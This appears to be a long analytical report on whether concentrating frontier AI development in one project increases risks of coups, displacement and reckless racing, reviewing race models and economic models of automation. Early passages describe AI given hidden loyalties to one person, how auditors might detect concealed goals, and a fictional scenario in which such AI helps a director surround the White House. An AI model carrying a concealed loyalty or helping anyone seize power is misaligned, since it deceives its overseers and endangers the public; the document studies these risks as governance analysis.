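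AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Researchers have trained models that conceal a goal, but Davidson and colleagues describe this deception as basic and easy to discover. Creating a hidden loyalty also takes a lot of technical work, which other staff at a large developer would probably notice. Davidson and colleagues expect both obstacles to weaken once AI systems do most AI research, because few people would then be watching.

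Centralisation matters more for hidden loyalties because outsiders may be the only people able to find them. In an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, auditors with access to a model's training data found an objective that the researchers had planted, while a team that could only question the model did not. If one project were far ahead, nobody outside it would have comparable expertise, and its own AI systems might be compromised and so unable to audit reliably. The government and the army would also depend on that project for everything, so one fault would affect every system they used.

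The argument about exclusive access to very capable AI is the one most closely connected to centralisation. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier developers to fall because of rising training costs, government mergers and the advantage to whoever automates AI research first. They also acknowledge evidence against this, having found four organisations for 2000 to 2020 and more than 20 since then in a database of the models with the highest training costs. Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been brief, which also suggests that access to the best AI has not yet narrowed to one company.

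That could change quickly if AI research became fully automated. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone would then produce three years' progress in four months. In that case, the four-month lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about a situation that has never occurred, but much of the case for a lasting lead depends on it being roughly right.

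Access could also narrow inside each organisation. Employees can use the best internal models today partly because they need them for research. If AI did the research, a chief executive could restrict access to a few people, and a head of state could demand it on grounds of national security. If this happened at each of ten competing companies, the public would face ten very powerful people, though they might at least obstruct one another.

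One of the report's fictional scenarios combines all of these dangers. The US government merges frontier AI development into a single project in 2030. Its director replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and these systems give later models a hidden loyalty to him. No outside organisation has good enough AI to notice, and he eventually uses the army's own machines to surround the White House. The story shows how a single project could remove several safeguards at once, but its authors chose events that would have this effect, so it doesn't test the claim any more than the scenarios in the previous section do.

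Davidson and colleagues think the risk is significantly higher with one frontier project than with several, though they do not say by how much. They consider it serious in both cases. They advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

A leader could also use AI to weaken democracy gradually, without robots or a coup. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader investigate every minor offence by political opponents, or read far more of what citizens write. It would also replace officials who might have leaked or delayed these efforts. This route requires less capable AI than a robot army does, and a leader could buy that AI in a competitive market. It therefore depends much more on control of the state than on the number of AI developers.

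### How losing work could weaken democracy

A ruler who no longer needs human soldiers may still need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the control people exercise deliberately, for example by voting, from the influence they have because institutions cannot function without them. They think this influence may matter more than deliberate control, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers. If AI took over most of their work, governments would raise more of their revenue from AI profits and have less financial reason to educate people or keep them content.

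Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that affects some oil-rich countries. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or credible threats. They expect AI to weaken this incentive more than oil does, because an oil state still needs people in its army and bureaucracy, and because oil can run out. But they don't think the outcome is fixed, and note that Oman's autocrat spent far more of his country's oil wealth on public services than Equatorial Guinea's did.

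Losing a job removes only the first of these two reasons, since unemployed people can still vote. Displacement leads to authoritarian rule only if something also makes elections ineffective or revolt hopeless. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, helps to explain why. In its model of democratisation, the poor occasionally have a chance to revolt. Elites could promise to share more wealth, but the promise isn't credible because they could break it once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise credible, and elites do so when repression would be worse for them than democracy.

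In a simple version of the model, the rich receive a share θ of national income. A revolution destroys a share μ of the economy and gives the poor the rest. The poor receive 1 − θ if they stay quiet and 1 − μ if they revolt, so they gain from revolting when θ is greater than μ. If θ is 50 per cent and μ is 40 per cent, for example, a revolution would raise the poor's share from 50 to 60 per cent of the original economy.

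If automation raised the share of the rich to 80 per cent, the poor would have 20 per cent by staying quiet and still 60 per cent by revolting. They would have more reason to revolt, and elites more reason to make concessions. But if automated security forces also made revolt so destructive that μ rose to 90 per cent, revolt would leave the poor with only 10 per cent, less than they would have by staying quiet. The numbers are invented, and Acemoglu and Robinson were not writing about AI, but their model suggests that job losses alone could strengthen demands for redistribution, and that the danger to democracy comes when AI also makes repression easier or revolt harder.

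Displaced workers would also lose the ability to strike, which lets people resist without weapons. Hadshar argues that strikes and uprisings would have no effect if AI ran both the economy and the army. Before AI reached that extreme, a few electricians or port workers might keep a great deal of leverage even if most office workers had lost theirs, so the share of jobs lost is a poor measure of lost bargaining power.

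Centralisation could make the problem worse by narrowing the tax base. Hadshar expects a government that received most of its revenue from two AI companies to serve mainly those companies' interests. This would be corporate power, as in the Silicon Blackmail scenario, but like state repression, it could leave the public without an effective check.

Some who expect people to lose influence do not expect a dictator to gain it. In a milder future described by Kulveit and colleagues, elections continue and public services may even improve, but politicians rely on AI systems to advise on laws, draft them and explain them. Citizens lose control, and politicians largely do too. This scenario better supports the claim that automation can make democracy meaningless than the claim that it puts an autocrat in charge.

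### Does it matter how many companies there are?

Kulveit and colleagues give critics of the centralisation claim their best argument. In their account, people can lose control without anyone seeking power. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to those that don't, and states that rely on human soldiers and officials fall behind their rivals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents. In its model, AI becomes widespread, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford basic necessities. Neither account requires a dominant developer, and strong competition could speed up the loss of control by making AI cheaper.

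Critics of centralisation can reply that people would still be safer with several independent developers, because a parliament or court could turn to another supplier if one sided with the government. This is a good answer to the danger of a coup, but having several developers would not restore bargaining power to people whose work nobody needs. The argument from job displacement is therefore mainly about automation and only secondarily about centralisation.

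### Companies and governments

A company that wanted to seize power would first have to overcome its own government, which has an army and can shut down a data centre by cutting off its electricity. Davidson and colleagues accept some of this. They find it more plausible that a company would first dominate industry, then turn its factories to weapons when the government challenged it, than that a chief executive would set out to build a private army in secret. They add that competition lawsuits often take years and that US law allows a monopoly that does not behave anti-competitively. Even so, the company would need robots that could run whole factories and a lead that lasted long enough to build them, and chip plants and power stations are hard to hide.

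Heads of state do not face this obstacle. They already command the army and can use emergency powers, so the reasons to doubt that a company could stage a coup apply much less to them. Measures against one kind of coup can also increase the risk of the other. Hadshar, who co-wrote the report on coups and so is not an independent source, warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. If AI were developed in a single state-run project, the government could no longer act as an outside check on the developer.

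### Wide access as a cause of surveillance

Decentralisation could lead to authoritarian measures too. If anyone could run a model that helped to make a biological weapon, governments would have a strong reason to monitor everyone. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, governments react to hacking in a similar way. Hadshar agrees that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

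Her co-authored report proposes a middle course between the two extremes, with access depending on what a system can do. Few people could use military AI, and several government bodies would oversee it. People who protect critical computer systems would get advanced hacking tools first. Employees and outside auditors would share access to AI that does AI research, and most of the public could use AI for strategy and planning. The scheme would reduce the need for mass surveillance without giving one person control of everything. It would fail if the ruler could decide who counted as a trusted auditor, so the report also proposes giving access to legislators from all the major parties.

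### Can rivals check one another?

If several developers were at a similar level, one company's AI could monitor another's. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that armed forces buy from more than one supplier. But if five defence contractors all used the leading company's AI to design their products, a hidden loyalty in that AI could spread to all five. Rivals also need enough access to inspect each other's systems and a reason to report what they find. They may all give way to the same government even if they compete fiercely for customers.

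A single project could copy some of these protections. Davidson and colleagues suggest that several private companies could sell access to its models, that the legislature could approve senior appointments, and that courts and allied countries could help oversee the project. A determined leader might remove these safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues think they would still help, because many people who would take power if it were easy would not try if it were hard.

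Would-be autocrats might also be afraid to replace human soldiers with AI if they suspected that a system had goals of its own. This fear protects against a coup only if they notice the problem. A leader could stage a successful coup with AI that only seemed obedient and then lose power to it, which would not restore democracy.

Much depends on what people expect and how early they act. Jedlička argues that people respond to their interpretation of a situation as well as to the facts. A sound bank, for example, can fail because its customers believe it will. He also cites the historian of military technology Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. On this view, soldiers and officials who expected AI to make them unnecessary could resist its introduction while the government still needed them. In the earlier illustration, they would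 have to do so before a reached T.

Coups often succeed because their leaders create the impression that they have already won, so nobody wants to be the last to resist. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army whose officers all take advice from the same AI system. Whoever controlled it could tell every officer at once that the rest of the army had joined the coup. If some officers used another developer's system, they might find out that this was untrue.

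## Models of how the number of developers affects safety

Independent developers could expose a coup, but each could also cause an accident, and competition gives them a reason to hurry. The simplest argument for a single project is based only on the risk of accidents. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If four of them closed, the risk would fall to 2 per cent.

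The total risk is lower if developers tend to fail together than if they fail independently. They use similar training methods, so a flaw in one company's systems may be present in everyone's. If either all five fail or none does, the total risk is 2 per cent and merging them would not reduce it. If about half of each developer's risk comes from a common flaw and the rest from its own mistakes, the total is 5.9 per cent. If only the first very capable AI can cause a catastrophe, because it quickly becomes dominant, the total risk from five equally careful developers is also 2 per cent.

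The calculation also treats the 2 per cent as fixed, but competition might raise it, and a merger might raise or lower it. Researchers use race models to estimate how much risk each developer would choose to take.

### The basic race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

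A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, so a reckless team beats any completely safe one when µ is 0.5, but recklessness seldom changes the result when µ is 10.

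Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team might have won anyway and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss are equal when:

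s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), which rises with the number of teams. With more competitors, a team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, but the benefit of reducing safety stays the same.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Writing k for en − e + 1, it chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can afford precautions, and weak ones gamble. The risk of disaster is:

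1 − nµ / [(n + 1)k] if µ is less than k

kⁿ / [(n + 1)µⁿ] if µ is k or more

In the third case, everyone's capability is public, and only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ. This is worth doing only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose s = Δ/e, again up to 1, without provoking a challenge. The average gap is µ/(n + 1), so it narrows as teams join. The risk of disaster is:

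1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] if µ is less than e

1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / [e(n + 1)µⁿ] if µ is e or more

### Two teams and five

The table applies these formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| What teams know | µ | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% |
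| Their own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In the model, extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. They make it less likely when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. At this level of enmity, extra teams start to reduce the risk when µ, the importance of capability, passes about 3.8, by which point the risk is only about 5 per cent. The model therefore shows fewer teams to be safer where the danger is greatest.

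The model is much less informative about having only one developer. In the model, a lone team has no rival, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. This result assumes that complete safety is possible and that there are no other reasons for haste, such as impatience or a director's ambition. Hadshar and Davidson point out that teams within a single project could still race one another.

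Lowering enmity can reduce risk as much as a merger. With five teams, µ at 1 and no information, the risk is 80 per cent at the maximum enmity of 1. Reducing the number of teams to two lowers the risk to 50 per cent, while keeping all five and reducing enmity to 0.2 lowers it to zero. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, trust-building and sharing discoveries.

Researchers have begun to test whether human players behave as the equilibrium implies, in studies such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

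### Luck and the losers' mistakes

The best score always wins in the original model, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If k is now a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of half a point, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 2 and more than 99 per cent of the time if m is 10. Races generally become more dangerous as m rises, because a small cut in safety then adds more to a state's chance of winning.

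Adding luck to the model also changes the original warning about information. States that learn one another's capabilities may compete less hard if they find they are far apart, or cut precautions if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive. In their main illustration, the switch comes at m = 6. They suggest that the United States took more risks with its missile programme in the late 1950s because it overestimated the Soviet one. Because information can have either effect, it is hard to judge whether public test scores, on which today's leading developers are close together, calm the competition or intensify it.

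In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect safety, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Let γ be the winner's share of the effect on safety and e the level of enmity. When neither state knows its capability, the level of safety each chooses is multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), unless it was already at the maximum. If both states count equally and enmity is 1, the level of safety is halved. Caution still reduces a state's chance of winning by as much as before, but it now protects against only half the danger. By the same reasoning, if ten developers could each cause an accident, each would have even less reason to be careful.

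### Models that vary the number of companies

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed total of resources is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a summary by Dziuda's university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

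When the number of companies is below the critical number, giving each of them more computing power and staff can reduce the risk, because they spend some of these resources on safety. Above that number, the extra resources make the race worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see a possible case for fewer, better-equipped developers, and also for a cautious public project that competes with private ones. The public project would add a developer but might still make the others more careful, depending largely on how cautious it was. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for safety-conscious developers do not reliably improve safety when those developers care only slightly more about it than their competitors do.

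Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower progress leaves more time to learn about safety, but a company that slows down may lose a commercial prize to a rival.

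A company accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough. For an industry acting together, the required reduction in cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of risk added up) is r, the rate at which it discounts future profits. For each of N competing companies it is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each company counts only 1/N of the danger that its speed adds. The second grows because each company has more rivals to take the prize from, although π falls a little. If r is 0.25 per cent a month, the requirement is 5.0 per cent a month for two companies, 8.3 per cent for three and 10.6 per cent for four.

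| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all companies | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing companies | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing companies | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With one company the formula reduces to r, so a monopolist would behave like an industry under the common rule. Going from five companies to two lowers the risk by 28 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. Merging most of an industry but leaving two strong competitors would therefore miss most of the reduction in risk.

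The numbers are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and Gan set κ so that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The table therefore shows how the danger might change with the number of companies if those inputs were right, not how dangerous AI is. The main result also holds under a different assumption about accidents. In the version above, adding a company adds danger only if everyone speeds up. If each company instead brings its own fixed danger, the required reduction falls slightly after the third company, to about 8.0 per cent for four and 7.5 per cent for five. Each company then slows down a little, but total risk still rises because there are more of them.

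### Slowing down without merging

The common rule achieves its 6 per cent without closing any company. According to Gan, several developers are a problem because they compete over timing, and anything that ends this competition would work as well as a merger. For example, if every company immediately published its findings on capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. But on this account, complete openness could make an industry as safe as a single closed project would.

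Two companies might restrain each other without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continuously choose their speed, from a complete pause to a full race. The firms can sustain a slow pace more easily when the danger is greater, when safety progresses faster and when they are more patient. Under some conditions, though, racing forever is the only equilibrium, and Gan notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in a two-firm game.

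Safety rules that do not limit speed reduce risk less. If every company had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, three racing companies would speed up, and the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but does not limit speed, so it does not slow the race in the model. Making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 per cent. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an online tool for exploring trade-offs between safety and performance, likewise warns that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

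### A rival abroad

A single Western project would still have a competitor if China kept its own programme. If the merged project in the five-developer calculation accepted a 10 per cent risk to stay ahead, the total risk would be slightly higher than the 9.6 per cent before the merger. Centralisation would be responsible for this increase only if the merger itself caused the extra haste. If the same foreign pressure would have led each of the five developers to accept a 10 per cent risk, their total would have been 41 per cent.

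A merger could also increase the total risk by alarming the rival, even if the new project were very careful. Suppose the merger cuts the Western risk of catastrophe from 9.6 to 2 per cent, but makes the Chinese programme hurry so much that its risk rises from 5 to 15 per cent. The combined risk then rises from 14.1 to 16.7 per cent. These figures are invented, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

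*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a leader and a follower who each decide when to deploy AI. Safety improves with research time, though by less each month, and each side weighs this improvement against the advantage of deploying first. A merger that lengthened the American lead would give the leader more time for research. Forethought concludes, slightly paradoxically, that faster American development could reduce racing, because the United States would have enough of a lead to slow down later, when AI became dangerous.

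However, a long lead might prompt the follower to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state will hold back a risky technology until it catches up, provided the two sides are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier result by Stafford and others that a larger gap reduces risk when enmity is low and increases it when enmity is high.

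The leader would also have to use its lead time for safety. Forethought warns that a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. A short lead would not add much safety either. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 47 per cent when the common rule allows at most 12 months of delay, and 6 per cent when there is no limit. The model has no foreign competitor, but a single project with a rival about a year behind would face a similar limit.

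### What a single project would lose

Rivals could look for accident risks in one another's systems as well as hidden loyalties, though most race models treat competitors only as a source of pressure. Forethought adds that rivals may publish safety research to look more responsible, and may build safer products if customers want them. Customer demand probably has a weak effect on the most serious dangers, since customers would have to tell a safe system from one that only appears safe.

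Regulators can also compare rival developers. If one company says that a test would take six months and another has already done it in two, officials can ask the first company why. If there were only one project, officials would have to accept its estimate or develop equal expertise themselves.

Secrecy would make this harder, because a project under military-style security could keep its failures from outside researchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing would promote secrecy and so weaken public debate about the risks. Legislators might not know much either. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Harry Truman did not learn of it while he was vice-president.

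A government that ran the project would also have to regulate itself, as did nuclear agencies that both promoted and regulated reactors. The officials who decided whether a model was safe could be the same ones who had promised the president a completion date. A separate inspectorate might help, but the president could overrule both the inspectorate and the project. A government that regulates private companies has less of its reputation invested in their success.

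### Security and time

One argument that a single project would be safer is that its models would be harder to steal. A developer whose leading model is stolen loses its lead, along with any time the lead would have allowed for safety work. Fewer projects means fewer security systems that can fail, and a single project would probably have a bigger budget and the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, which could attract stronger attacks, and earlier ones, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined.

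Forethought can't say which effect would be larger, but it expects centralisation to help more against minor thieves than against China, which has the resources for a serious attack and would have an even stronger motive. Governments could also provide good security to several companies, or require it of them, without merging them.

A single project's other main advantage is having no domestic rivals to race. It could delay a release without losing customers or investors to them. In Gan's model, the gain is very large compared with five companies under no rules, but it disappears if the five are under an enforced common limit on speed.

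### Hadshar and Davidson's judgement

Hadshar and Davidson stress that the overall effect is very unclear, but they tentatively guess that centralisation would do more harm than good. They don't think it would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because China would probably speed up and they consider it quite feasible for the government to regulate the worst effects of competition among Western companies without centralising. They therefore give more weight to the danger that a single project would give a few people too much power.

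They list several ways they could be wrong. Regulation to slow a domestic race might be very unlikely without a central project. China might lack the chips to respond, in which case a merger would lengthen the American lead. It might also be possible to secure one project well enough but not several. They have seen no convincing design that would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became powerful, but someone could produce one.

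Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at below 10 per cent, so even a merger that removed it completely would reduce it by less than 10 percentage points. A modest increase in the risk of permanent dictatorship could outweigh that benefit. Someone who accepted the 75 per cent figure in Gan's example could reasonably accept a much greater risk of dictatorship in return for a large cut in the risk of catastrophe. Hadshar and Davidson have not modelled this trade-off.

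Officials who are too slow or too close to industry to regulate five companies would probably also struggle to run a single project well. Weak regulation is therefore a reason to merge the companies only if a government would find it easier to run one project than to regulate several, or could attract better people to run it.

### Private companies under public rules

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more private companies build AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety standards, could block dangerous products and could halt work on more advanced models until the company met certain conditions. It would also promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign shareholders to sell.

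Foreign shareholding would improve safety mainly by making the race less hostile. In Bostrom's example, a single rival country could own up to perhaps 20 per cent of the company, so it would receive some of the profits and have some say even if its own programme lost. In the race model he wrote with Armstrong and Shulman, this would reduce e. With two teams, µ at 1 and no information, reducing e from 1 to 0.5 would lower the risk from 50 per cent to zero.

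Real governments would be harder to persuade. The United States might restrict sales of its best AI for military reasons, and Bostrom accepts that China could pursue its own projects even if it owned many American shares. He expects investment to make rivals slightly less determined, and perhaps to be decisive if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous.

He also argues that his model would be fairer than nationalisation, because an American state project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 for complete inequality. He calculates 0.96 for a project that Americans owned equally and estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. The coefficient is a better measure of how money would be divided than of how control would be, because he would allow some shares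 to carry more votes than others. In his illustration, each share in the most powerful class has 1,000 votes and each ordinary share has one. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the most powerful class, and everyone else held ordinary shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. His single-company version would be quite centralised, since the government could hinder competitors and let the company buy them. He notes one argument for having a single company that fits the race models. If one of several companies declined to develop a harmful product, another could sell it instead, but a sole developer's refusal would be final unless the government objected.

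Public oversight might still be too slow, because AI could advance faster than officials can write regulations. Bostrom suggests that the government might place representatives inside the company or create a board to monitor it continuously. At the extreme, the government and the company could form a public-private partnership. That would let officials react quickly, but they would lose some of their independence in judging the company's safety.

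## Economic models and labour-market data on displacement

Global share ownership of the kind Bostrom proposes would spread the profits from AI more widely, but job losses depend more directly on what employers have to pay for AI, and so partly on how many companies sell it. Economists' standard model of automation usually assumes that machines come from a competitive market, so studying centralisation requires adding the suppliers to the model.

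### How an employer decides what to automate

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. An employer automates a task when a machine can do it at a lower cost than a person. For example, a law firm might use AI to search documents but still send people to court.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect, and conclude that automation always reduces labour's share of the value produced. Automation doesn't always reduce the number of jobs, because cheaper production can increase sales. Suppose a company employs ten people on ten tasks and automates four of the tasks. It then needs six people to produce the same amount. If lower prices raise its sales by half, it needs nine people, and if they double its sales, it needs twelve.

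New tasks can also make up for lost ones, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. They attribute slower employment growth in the United States over three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks help workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. If an AI system could learn each new task as quickly as a person, it would weaken the reinstatement effect, whether one company sold it or many did.

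### One supplier or several

A simple example shows how the number of suppliers could matter. The numbers are invented, and none of the economists discussed here uses them. Suppose having people do a task costs between $0 and $40 an hour, with tasks spread evenly over that range. AI can do every task equally well, and an hour of its work costs the supplier $5.

If several suppliers compete until the price falls to $5, employers automate every task for which a person costs more than that. These tasks make up 35/40, or 87.5 per cent, of the total. A single supplier with one price, p, would instead choose the price that gives the highest profit per hour of work in the economy:

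(p − 5) × (40 − p) / 40

The first bracket is the profit on each hour sold, and the rest is the share of tasks that employers automate at that price. Profit is highest at a price of $22.50, halfway between $5 and $40. Employers then automate 17.5/40, or 43.75 per cent, of tasks, half as many as under competition. People keep the tasks that cost between $5 and $22.50, although a machine could do them for less. Employers automate the better-paid tasks, those above $22.50, under monopoly as well as under competition.

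The result for two or more suppliers depends on how they compete. If they sell identical products and can serve any number of customers, two are enough to push the price down to $5. If each first decides how much computing capacity to build and then sells all of it, the price stays above $5. In the standard model of this second case, employers automate 58 per cent of tasks with two suppliers and 73 per cent with five. Competition over capacity may be closer to how an industry works when it has to order chips and power years ahead.

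The example also assumes that a merger would not change what AI can do, although it might. Suppose competing suppliers' AI can do only half of the tasks at each level of pay, while a single project's AI can do all of them. Employers would automate 43.75 per cent of tasks in both cases, so a merger that sped up research would increase displacement only if it more than doubled the range of tasks AI could do. A merger that slowed research would reduce displacement through both a higher price and less capable AI.

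### When a single supplier displaces just as many people

A monopolist prices AI too high for cheaper tasks only because it would have to offer the lower price to everyone. If it can charge more for legal work than for answering telephones, it can sell AI for the cheaper task without lowering its price for the expensive one. Suppose it charges $22.50 for tasks that cost more than that when a person does them, and $13.75 for the rest. Employers would then automate about 66 per cent of tasks. If the monopolist could set a separate price for each task, just below the cost of a person, they would automate 87.5 per cent, the same as under competition.

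The table shows who gains from every 100 hours of work in the example.

| Arrangement | Tasks automated | Supplier's profit | Employers' saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers | 87.5% | $0 | $1,531 |
| Single supplier, one price | 43.75% | $766 | $383 |
| Single supplier, a price for each task | 87.5% | $1,531 | almost $0 |

A real supplier would not know exactly what each task was worth to a customer, and customers who paid a low price might resell the service. But it could partly match its prices to that value by selling different versions to different industries, or by charging per completed case instead of per hour.

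Rules against price discrimination could therefore protect some jobs, though that is not their purpose. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, suggest that governments could borrow from the regulation of electricity and other utilities if AI becomes as widely used. US utility law requires similar customers to pay the same price for similar services. If a regulator forced the monopolist in the example to charge everyone the same price, automation would fall from 87.5 to 43.75 per cent. The total gain from automation would fall by a quarter, because people would keep doing work that machines could do for less.

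The supplier could also enter its customers' markets. Suppose it opens an accountancy firm whose tasks span the whole range from $0 to $40. It can use its own AI at $5 an hour, so it automates 87.5 per cent of the work and spends an average of $4.69 per hour of work. A rival that buys AI at $22.50 an hour spends an average of $16.17. The supplier's firm would probably take most of the rival's business, and the rival's accountants would lose their jobs even though their employer had automated much less.

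Korinek and Vipra point out that this kind of expansion, called vertical integration, can benefit consumers because a combined company adds only one profit margin, whereas a separate AI supplier and accountancy firm would each add their own. But the combined company could also deny its rivals access to the AI and then raise its own prices. It would then sell less, and so need fewer hours of work from both people and machines. At least one large monopolist, AT&T, has automated its own staff's work, replacing most of its telephone operators with automatic switching.

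If AI capability stays the same, the usual claim that centralisation displaces workers is therefore wrong for a single supplier that charges every customer the same price. A single supplier that tailors its prices or is vertically integrated can cause as much displacement as competing suppliers, but it needs more capable AI or another advantage to cause more.

### Jobs lost and money gained

The same amount of automation could be worse for workers under a monopoly than under competition, because the gains are divided differently. In the table, AI replaces people in the same tasks whether suppliers compete or a monopolist tailors its prices. Under competition, employers save $1,531 and may pass some of it on in lower prices, which would increase sales and create work in the tasks people still do. With tailored prices, employers save almost nothing and have no reason to cut their own prices.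 The monopolist's owners would spend some of their profit, but not necessarily on goods or services that displaced workers could provide.

Labour's share of income can also fall while total pay rises. If national income grew from 100 to 150 and labour's share fell from 60 to 45 per cent, workers as a group would receive 67.5 instead of 60, though some of them could still lose their jobs. The Government Office for Science expects a large part of the gains from AI to go to frontier companies, their investors and the owners of key inputs, because it expects the market to remain concentrated to 2030. This prediction about income could come true with very little unemployment.

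The best-known evidence on concentration and labour's share comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), in which David Autor and colleagues used US census data on companies from 1982 to 2012. Labour's share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated, mainly because business moved to large companies that already spent a smaller part of their revenue on staff.

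Labour's share of total revenue can fall even if every company keeps paying workers the same share of its own revenue. For example, one company might pay workers 40 per cent of its revenue and another 70 per cent. If their sales are equal, labour receives 55 per cent of the total. If the first company's share of sales grows to 80 per cent, labour receives only 46 per cent. The number of jobs could rise or fall, depending on whether the first company's success makes the whole market larger.

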